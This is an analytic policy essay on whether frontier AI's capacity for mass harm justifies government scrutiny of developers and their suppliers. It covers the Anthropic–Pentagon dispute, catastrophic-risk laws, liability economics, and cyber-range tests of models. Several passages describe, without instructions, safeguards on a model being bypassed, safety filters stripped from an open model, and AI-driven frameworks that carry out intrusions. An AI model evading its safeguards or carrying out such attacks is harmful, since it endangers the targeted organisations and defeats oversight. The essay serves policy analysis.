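# Whether the capacity of frontier AI for mass-scale harm justifies government scrutiny of its developers and their supply chains

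## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of them say their products could help people mount devastating cyber attacks or build biological weapons, or could displace much of the workforce. Many people see such statements as a reason for the state to scrutinise how the companies govern themselves, what terms they set for customers and who supplies them. Others accept that the state has an interest but want it to act through general laws. Sceptics doubt that the dangers are real, or that government is the right remedy.

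The question became urgent in early 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In response, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred the company from federal work and designated it a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held the designation unlawful in August (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different statute in September, and Anthropic's petition for rehearing was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

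### Models, developers and usage policies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. This definition shifts as the technology advances, but lawmakers need something they can measure. California's legislators chose the amount of computation used in training. Their 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains. Computation is easier to measure than danger, but it is only a proxy for danger, and critics attacked an earlier California bill on that ground.

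A developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. A hospital or bank that builds a service on someone else's model is a customer, and the argument does not directly concern it.

A usage policy is the part of a developer's terms of service that lists what customers may not do with a model. It can vary by customer. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military work was looser than its ordinary commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. A usage policy is only a promise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the military and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Two other kinds of control act on the software itself. Training shapes how a model responds, and safeguards detect harmful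 activity in the commercial version and sometimes intervene. A government review of a developer's terms would examine the contract and may reveal little about the training or safeguards.

### Two meanings of "supply chain"

Defence officials use "supply-chain risk" to mean the risk that an adversary could spy on the state or sabotage it through something the state has bought. In this usage, the developer is the supplier and the state is the customer. A supply-chain-risk designation is the US government's formal finding that a supplier poses this risk to national security systems, and it excludes the supplier's products from the work the designation covers.

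The supply chain of AI consists of the companies that provide developers with enormous numbers of specialised chips and the data centres to run them. Few companies can provide either. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* lists Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Samsung on the chip side, together with a small number of cloud providers, and calls this chain a chokepoint that governments can actually use. Governments would act on these suppliers in order to reach the developers that depend on them.

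Both meanings applied in the 2026 quarrel, because a finding about Anthropic as a supplier could have deprived it of its own suppliers. Hegseth's directive told defence contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Several of the companies that sell Anthropic its chips and computing are themselves government contractors, so strict enforcement could have cut it off from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* pointed out. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan discuss that prospect in The Frontier's *Anthropic, State, and Utopia with Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan*, and they see this punishment, not the contract, as the real issue.

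### Five steps of scrutiny

Scrutiny covers any state inquiry into a company or control over it. The forms it takes differ so much that a bare "for" or "against" tells one very little. They can be set on a ladder, ordered roughly by how much of the company's freedom to decide passes to the state:

1. Disclosure. SB 53 obliges developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, and gives no official the power to stop a release.
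2. Outside audit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body, tests frontier models that developers volunteer.
3. Approval before release. Just Security proposes a regulator that could test a finished model and keep it off the market if the risk is too high.
4. Exclusion from government work. The designation of Anthropic is the leading example.
5. Compulsion or state control. In February 2026 Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions.

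The ladder simplifies the range of options. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, groups the policy levers available to the US government into thirteen sets. The levers include inspectors permanently stationed inside companies, licences for large training runs, and government seats on company boards. The essay predicts that the government will combine these as its concerns grow and will take full ownership only as a last resort.

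An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. This belongs with voluntary audit, though it resembles the approval step, because the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Exclusion is the hardest step to place because its severity depends on the company and the terms. It would barely affect a company with no public-sector customers, while a version that also binds contractors could be ruinous. An agency's simple preference for another vendor hardly counts as scrutiny.

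A reason that justifies a mild step may fall well short of justifying a stronger one. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model could help attackers break into hospital networks. A regulator then has ample reason to ask for the test results, since if the worry proves unfounded, the developer has only done some paperwork and perhaps exposed a trade secret to more people. To block the release, the regulator would also need a result it can check and some threshold that the model has crossed, because a mistaken block keeps a useful product from everyone. The same test results give almost no reason to make the company hand the model to the army, because the model would still be dangerous if the state ran it.

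Anthropic said its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, and withheld it from general release in the spring of 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* contends that a developer that does this has conceded the central premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Such a developer may have done so, but California's disclosure law rests on the same premise. Accepting the premise therefore does not settle which step a government should take, a point that people on several sides of the debate overlook.

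### The premises

The argument for scrutiny has five premises.

1. Frontier models can cause or enable mass-scale harm (death, injury, damage or disruption on the scale of a disaster), or soon will.
2. Preventing such harm is a task of the state where markets and courts fail to prevent it.
3. Whether the harm happens depends partly on decisions inside the developer and on the terms it sets.
4. It depends also on the developer's suppliers.
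5. The state cannot judge any of this without looking.

Therefore the state has good reason for some scrutiny of developers and their suppliers.

Premise 1 combines a claim about the present with a forecast, and much of the evidence for both comes from the developers. A capability claim is any statement, by anyone, about what a model can do or soon will do. A company may have commercial motives for making one. Timing also affects which step is justified, because the prospect of a danger in two years is a fair reason to start collecting information now but a much weaker reason to seize anything.

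Premise 2 is conditional, and the argument depends on whether its condition holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how the failure comes about: companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, many of the harms fall on third parties, and a company that delays a release for further tests risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Lawsuits only partly correct this, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a hypothetical company with assets of $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss to society is $1 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $100 million of it. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, gives the extreme case: if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be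 left to hold the developer liable.

Premise 2 supports scrutiny aimed at disasters, but gives little support for general supervision of everything AI companies do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identified several distortions in how much care AI developers take to prevent catastrophic accidents, including a race for market share and too little spending on safety research. It found far less evidence of distortion where accidents are frequent and small.

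The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) supports premise 3, stating that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". For example, Anthropic alone decided to hold back Mythos, and Just Security observes that no government could have stopped a wider release. However, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), the leading models perform about equally well. If so, one developer's caution only briefly delays a capability before a competitor offers it. The premise then applies better to the developers as a group than to any one of them, which is a reason to prefer rules that bind them all.

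Premise 4 extends the argument to companies that don't train frontier models themselves. In mid-2026 Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, reportedly alerted US officials to a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, another Anthropic model, and the government temporarily restricted access to it. The Cairo Review infers that cloud providers may become something like regulators. Since a company in that position can prevent harm or overlook it, the state may want to know which it is doing.

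Premise 5 explains why the conclusion is about scrutiny. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but not one that the developer is still training or has decided not to release. The premise also gives people who fear state control a reason to welcome the lower steps. According to the Cairo Review, one event that could push the US government towards a takeover is a jump in capability that regulators hear about too late or cannot evaluate themselves.

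The conclusion leaves open which step the state should take and which body should take it, and it does not cover every reason a state might have for acting. For instance, when Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic, he treated Claude as essential to national security and wanted the use of it. The five premises are all about preventing harm, so they neither support that aim nor rule it out.

A bolder argument goes beyond scrutiny to government coercion or control of developers. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. Noahpinion agrees, arguing that a state must keep its monopoly on the use of force. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) argues that developers brought this response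 on themselves by comparing AI to nuclear weapons for years, since an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to control a technology of that kind.

Thompson's argument depends almost entirely on the analogy. He granted in March 2026 that the models of the day were obviously no rival to the US military, so his case rests on where the technology is heading. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of frontier AI, adds that Thompson slides from predicting what powerful states do to telling people to accept it. Both criticisms seem right. Neither refutes the claim that a company with the power of an army would be intolerable, but that claim applies equally to every frontier developer.

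### General rules, or no role for the state

The main counterargument accepts most or all of the premises but objects to how the government carries out the scrutiny. Its supporters want rule-based scrutiny, in which the state publishes criteria in advance, applies them to every company that meets them, gives reasons for its decisions, and allows a court to review them. They oppose reactive scrutiny, in which officials target a particular company after an event or a dispute, using powers not designed for the case. Wiblin compares this position to supporting a fire chief's authority to close streets but objecting when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through. He argues that if officials truly believed companies were building the equivalent of private nuclear weapons, they would ask Congress for legislation and deal with the whole industry. Ball, quoted in Noahpinion,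 concedes that the military probably should not accept policy limits from a vendor, but he objects that the Pentagon threatened the company's existence when it could have cancelled the contract and explained why.

Defenders of the Pentagon reply that the state has its own needs as a buyer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor on which military missions depend creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. That is a sound reason to change vendors, but it is less clear that it supports any further action.

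A more serious difficulty for the counterargument is that the rules may not be written in time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that existing models of oversight were developed for slower technologies, whose risks people could describe in advance and mostly undo. Yet it ultimately recommends legislation, with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions, because a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Overcoming the difficulty depends largely on whether a law can settle who decides, on what evidence and how fast, without specifying the next danger in advance.

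The more sceptical position rejects premise 1 or premise 2. Someone who rejects premise 1 holds that models provide little uplift, meaning that a would-be attacker does hardly better with a model than with other available tools. If that is true and stays true, the rest of the argument fails. Someone who rejects premise 2 may accept that the danger is real but expect competition, insurance and lawsuits to contain it, or expect the state to do more damage than it prevents. The White House has at times seemed to reject premise 2. Around the time of the June order, it denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. But the order itself set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber attacks, which suggests that the administration took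 the danger seriously and, at least on paper, objected to compulsory review.

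## What counts as mass-scale harm and why it concerns the state

### Capability, hazard, risk and harm

People often confuse capability, hazard, harm and risk when they argue about dangerous AI. A capability is a task that a model can perform and how well it performs it in given conditions. A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm, and harm is the damage itself, such as death or injury. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the words in roughly this way, and *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk almost identically.

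A model can have a dangerous capability and still pose very little risk, because the risk also depends on who can use it. Suppose a company trains a model that can coach a novice through making a nerve agent, but keeps it on a computer with no network connection, which only three vetted chemists may use. Now suppose the company opens the same model to 500 million people without safeguards. If one person in ten million tried to make the agent, and one attempt in a thousand succeeded, there would be 50 attempts and about a 5% chance that at least one would succeed. A thief who copied the model from the isolated computer and published it would have the same effect.

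The one-in-a-thousand figure stands for everything the model cannot supply, such as ingredients, equipment and practical skill. Nobody knows the real figure. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that how much AI raises the real-world risk is very uncertain because of the practical barriers to making such weapons. A test that finds a dangerous capability therefore provides only part of the evidence needed to support premise 1.

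### What the laws count

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words, based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an unofficial copy of the Californian statute, and the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026). New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version concerned "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. The amendment replaced this with California's term, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

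| | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Threshold | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | No figure for deaths or damage |
| Causal link | The developer's handling of the model will "materially contribute" to the harm, in a single incident | The risk is specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, and can spread at scale |
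| Kinds of danger | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyber attack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Significant effects on the EU market through the model's reach, or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| Left out | Information available in similar form from sources other than AI models of this kind; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Risks that less advanced models pose equally |

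American legislators could have chosen different figures. According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people. A single airliner crash would exceed the threshold of 50. "Mass-scale harm" in these laws therefore includes events much smaller than a pandemic or the collapse of a national power grid.

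The causal test matters as much as the numbers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier New York bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Read literally, that test would exclude most of the disasters people worry about, because an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening is not a probable consequence. The "materially contribute" test is looser. It can cover a developer whose model supplied one important step in a terrorist's plan, even though the terrorist decided to attack.

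The American definition has surprising gaps. It covers a model that gives a person expert help with a biological weapon, but it covers a cyber attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang closely directs a model as it breaks into hospital networks, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however many patients die. The definition also exempts lawful federal activity, so a lawful military operation would not count whatever its death toll. That excludes much of what Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled about. The single-incident rule makes it hard to count a fraud that takes $1,000 from each of two million people, and it leaves out gradual job losses. New York does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. California's legislators added a similar exemption, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly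 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The exemption for available information compares a model with textbooks and websites but not with other AI models, so a developer cannot claim the exemption because a rival's product gives the same answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "marginal risk" more leniently, as the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that equals its competitors might add almost no marginal risk and still meet the statutory definition.

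Europe's definition is much broader. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, mentions weapons, cyber attacks and models that copy themselves, but also discriminatory content, disinformation and harm to democratic processes. The law's main numerical threshold is based on computation. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Sayssa, 2025, *Systemic risk*). That is a tenth of the American figure. A separate European term, "serious incident", covers an AI failure that leads directly or indirectly to a single death. The European wording leaves much more to the judgement of officials than the American threshold, which a company can apply fairly easily to a given disaster.

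### Why liability may not be enough

Most victims of an engineered epidemic would never have dealt with the company whose model helped cause it. When a product injures its buyers, they can pay less for it or go elsewhere, so the seller has some reason to take care even without a lawsuit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that this pressure is much weaker when the victims are not customers, so legal liability must provide most of the incentive. Liability can also be defended as fair. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites the legal scholar George Fletcher's principle that those who impose a risk on others far out of proportion to the risk they face in return should pay for the harm, whether or not they were careless.

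Lawyers would call the $100 billion company in the earlier example "judgment-proof" because it has too few assets to compensate its victims in full. The economist Steven Shavell argued that such a company will disregard any liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this argument to small firms that sell automated legal advice to thousands of people.

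A firm worth half as much, $50 billion, might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the same $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm's expected liability is at most $50 million, so liability alone gives it at most a twentieth of the proper incentive.

The shortfall weakens the firm's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a safety measure costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of disaster. It saves society $500 million a year in expected harm but saves the firm only $25 million in expected liability, so a firm that looked only at its legal exposure would not pay for it. Such a firm would also gain nothing from a measure that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion, because either sum would bankrupt it.

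*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental hazards, and some evidence that compulsory insurance reduces it. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, though he openly acknowledges the limits of insurance.

Compulsory insurance for the full $1 trillion would solve the problem in principle, but no insurer could sell it. A fair premium would be $1 billion a year, and if the insurer halved it for a firm that adopted the safety measure, the firm would spend the $200 million to save $500 million. The firm would not buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be insuring losses it would never have to bear. Trout estimates that commercial insurance for one company is limited to about $20 billion, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, which a single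 $1 trillion claim would nearly exhaust. A $20 billion policy at a fair price would raise the firm's expected yearly cost from $50 million to $70 million, or 7% of the expected harm.

The nuclear industry offers a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US government agreed to cover some of nuclear operators' losses, and later shifted more of the burden to a shared industry pool. But because the scheme charged essentially flat rates, as Trout observes, it raised money for victims without rewarding careful operators.

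Concern for its reputation gives a company some reason to prevent a disaster, since causing one would lose it customers and staff. But its rivals would suffer too, as the wider nuclear industry did after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Because each company bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, each has too little reason to prevent it.

The firm's wish to survive could matter more. If its assets are worth $50 billion but its owners also expect future profits worth $150 billion, they stand to lose $200 billion, and the incentive rises from a twentieth to a fifth. (If the $50 billion is the firm's market value, it already includes those profits.) But the wish to survive can also make a firm less careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that mainly fears failing for lack of profit takes even less care than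 its limited assets would predict. A young developer that is quickly using up its cash to compete with richer rivals may be in that position. The hope of a government rescue weakens the incentive further.

The judgment-proof argument also depends on the size of the company. Trout considers it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would exceed what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft could pay, and finds that other distortions matter more than judgment-proofness across the industry. A firm worth $2 trillion could pay for the whole disaster in the example, and even the $50 billion firm could pay for damage at the statutory threshold of $1 billion. The argument is therefore strong for the very worst disasters and for smaller developers, but weak for the lesser disasters that the American laws also cover. State action on those lesser disasters needs other justification, such as the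 difficulty of proving in court that a model contributed to an attack. New York's law does little to ease that difficulty, because it gives victims no new right to sue and leaves a large developer free to argue that somebody else caused the harm.

### Other products that could kill many people

States inspect the makers of some dangerous products but not others. In the United States, laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and admit inspectors. Companies that handle nuclear material or manufacture explosives need licences. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies passengers. Developers of encryption software and makers of ordinary computers face no comparable oversight, although terrorists can use encryption to hide their plans and every cyber attack requires a computer.

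The difference is better explained by how much the outcome depends on the maker's own care than by the possible death toll. A badly designed wing can kill passengers without anyone else doing anything wrong, and a careless laboratory can start an outbreak. A computer manufacturer can do little to stop its customers from committing crimes without severely limiting the machine for everyone. The death toll is a weaker explanation because a plane crash usually kills at most a few hundred people, and a cyber attack on a power grid in winter could kill more.

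The case for inspection also depends on whether it can work and whom it would burden. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to produce, so a modest number of inspectors can track it, whereas anyone can easily copy an encryption program. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition until the 1990s, then largely relaxed the rules as the software spread anyway. Controls on encryption also mostly affect people who use it for innocent reasons, such as shopping online, while controls on smallpox burden few people because very few have a legitimate use for it.

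Frontier models fit neither group neatly. They have as many harmless uses as computers do. But only a few companies can train them, and while a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can choose who uses it, block dangerous requests and correct faults. In those conditions the comparison with aircraft is reasonable. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), others can download and run it, and the model is more like encryption software. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) reported that a similarly capable open model appeared roughly two years after OpenAI's GPT-3, and that stripping the safety filters from one of Meta's open models cost less than $200 in technical resources. Inspection is therefore most useful before release, and its benefits may last only until other developers catch up.

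### Regulating uses or the technology

The comparison with computers suggests the objection that the state should regulate harmful uses and leave a general technology alone. This was British policy for several years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes a government paper of July 2022 as saying that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". The government paper left regulation to the existing regulators in each sector.

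The policy has advantages. Hacking and the deliberate release of pathogens are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses. A rule against those acts doesn't burden harmless users. Existing regulators also know their own fields, and a financial regulator understands lending better than a new AI agency would. The state can also strengthen defences close to the point of harm. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can keep offline backups of their records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists many measures of this kind, though it recommends no particular policy and finds little evidence so far of how well they work against threats from AI.

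Anderljung and Korinek agree that rules on use can deal with many of the problems, but argue that some decisions have to come earlier. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, defenders should be able to use it to fix them before hackers get access, and that depends on when and to whom the developer releases it. A model can also cause damage that neither its user nor its developer intended, in which case there is no harmful use to forbid. One can add that criminal penalties come too late to prevent a mass killing and hardly deter an attacker who expects to die. A state can regulate both a technology and its uses, as aviation law does by covering the aircraft, the pilot, the maintenance and even the passengers.

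British experience gives this reply only modest support. Ritchie and colleagues describe how ChatGPT's release in late 2022 increased doubts about relying on rules on how AI is used. The government set up an AI Safety Institute, and its successor, elected in 2024, promised to regulate development of the most advanced AI but had not done so by mid-2025. This is evidence that officials changed their minds, not that the old policy failed. Markus Anderljung is an author of both papers, so they are not independent evidence.

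Anderljung and Korinek acknowledge that upstream regulation is also difficult because a regulator has to identify dangerous models in advance. Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Even developers may not know what a model can do. Users had been experimenting with GPT-3 for nine months before researchers discovered how much better it performed when told to think step by step. If small open models came to dominate the field, Anderljung and Korinek would consider shifting the emphasis of regulation back to how models are used. These concessions are a strong objection to a rule that keeps models off the market, but a much weaker objection to a duty to test them and report the results.

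### The value judgements in "risk"

Setting a threshold for harm also means deciding whose losses count. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that the notion of risk hides judgements about whose interests matter most and tends to exclude marginalised groups. Drawing on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry notes that regulators must decide who or what is at risk, and how much risk is tolerable, before they can measure anything.

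Under the American laws, 51 serious injuries in one incident can meet the threshold, but a biased model's unfair treatment of a million people cannot. The European recital does mention such bias. California's statute requires officials to reconsider every year which models and developers it should cover, but not the threshold of 50 people.

Fry is right that these are value judgements, but a law about harmful uses would also require them, because somebody has to decide which uses are harmful. When a threshold is a published number, critics can at least see what they are disputing. Preventing the sudden death of large numbers of people is also one of the least contentious aims a state can have. The objection is stronger against a broad category such as Europe's, where officials must weigh disinformation against epidemics, or against any claim that a threshold came from science alone.

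Fry's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, in which nobody can calculate either the probability of a bad outcome or its size. The example of the $50 billion firm assumes a probability of 1 in 1,000, but no developer or regulator can yet produce a reliable figure for a real model. Without one, it is hard to set a fair insurance premium or to show that banning a model would prevent more harm than it would cause. But the same ignorance is a good reason to require test results and incident reports, since better estimates will have to come from such evidence.

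## Evidence on cyber attacks and biological weapons

### Tests of the Mythos models and their successors

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to a handful of organisations that run critical infrastructure. It committed $100 million to Project Glasswing, a programme that helps them strengthen their systems before attackers have a comparable tool. Just Security notes that reports emerged later that month that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

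Most early claims about Mythos Preview came from its developer, Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, provided an independent check. AISI first tested the model on capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

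These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range about industrial control equipment, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

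The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access, but declined to say whether it could beat good defences.

AISI tested a newer version in May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Later in the year, it tested three OpenAI models on a harder range.

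| Results published | Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one run that a technical fault cut short |
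| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good models would show a gap at least that large, in that direction, nearly one time in five. The December results leave no such doubt. AISI had planted a route for the model to find in the earlier ranges, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted route. Both Astra models found their own way through it without human help.

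KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the median successful run on AISI's range cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had spent five months building the range, and models solved it the first time it was used. If a law ties a decision to a particular test, the test may be out of date before the law takes effect.

Zero Energy had no security team or real users, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised on the design, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British corporate networks, mainly those that neglect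 basic standards.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs, so the results measure what the models can do. A member of the public using the commercial product would get less help. That difference disappears if someone bypasses the safeguards, steals the model or publishes the weights of an equally capable one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that such a publication has already happened for an earlier level of skill. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and the model performs about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three of AISI's newer ranges, though neither finished the hardest one.

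The pace of growth in AI cyber capabilities is hard to predict. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Capabilities would grow just under threefold a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

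### Attacks on real organisations

On 3 November 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Software makers were already fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and AI was helping them find and fix flaws faster. But *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of these flaws. Three weeks after Horne's warning, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

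The attackers used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that security professionals wrote to test defences. A person sets a goal, and the software uses an AI model to split it into steps, run hacking tools, read the results and choose the next move. It does this against many targets at once.

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and that the tools inside the frameworks gave them only what a typical attacker would already have. The frameworks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than a person. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though future ones may not be. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

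A sceptic could use that finding to argue that a government might prevent more harm by making hospitals and councils install updates than by inspecting AI developers. But organisations have had this advice for years, and many have not followed it. They often got away with it because attackers had limited time. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten digital key that once might have gone unnoticed for years but that an attacker can now find in minutes.

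The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, together with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access. A developer cannot enforce its usage policy on someone who runs an open model on their own machine. Attacks carried out this way support premise 1, that models enable harm, better than premise 3, that the harm depends on the developer's decisions and terms.

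American agencies have been less specific. On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been running such campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. It named no victims and gave no count, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). That week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure organisations, but it did not separate attempts from break-ins.

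Private companies have published better figures. Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state used a framework called ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud environments. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a campaign by another group based in China against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. The attackers planted malware at nine of them.

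The ARTEX case suggests that withdrawing code after its release may not stop its spread. The ARTEX code appeared in July and was gone from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. The Hacker News reports that a count in late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers.

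According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, a more than sevenfold rise in the daily rate. Observers suspect AI in many of these cases, but a count of reports cannot establish the cause, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. Outages that autumn on Microsoft's platforms and at several US federal agencies are another reason for caution, because officials attributed most of them to technical faults, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

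The harm in these accounts is real, but none of them reports a death or gives a total for the losses. Nobody has shown that any single incident came near the 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in the American state laws. Those laws might not have counted the campaigns even if the damage had been much worse, because people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs. So far there are only forecasts of attacks on the scale of a disaster, such as the expectation in NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

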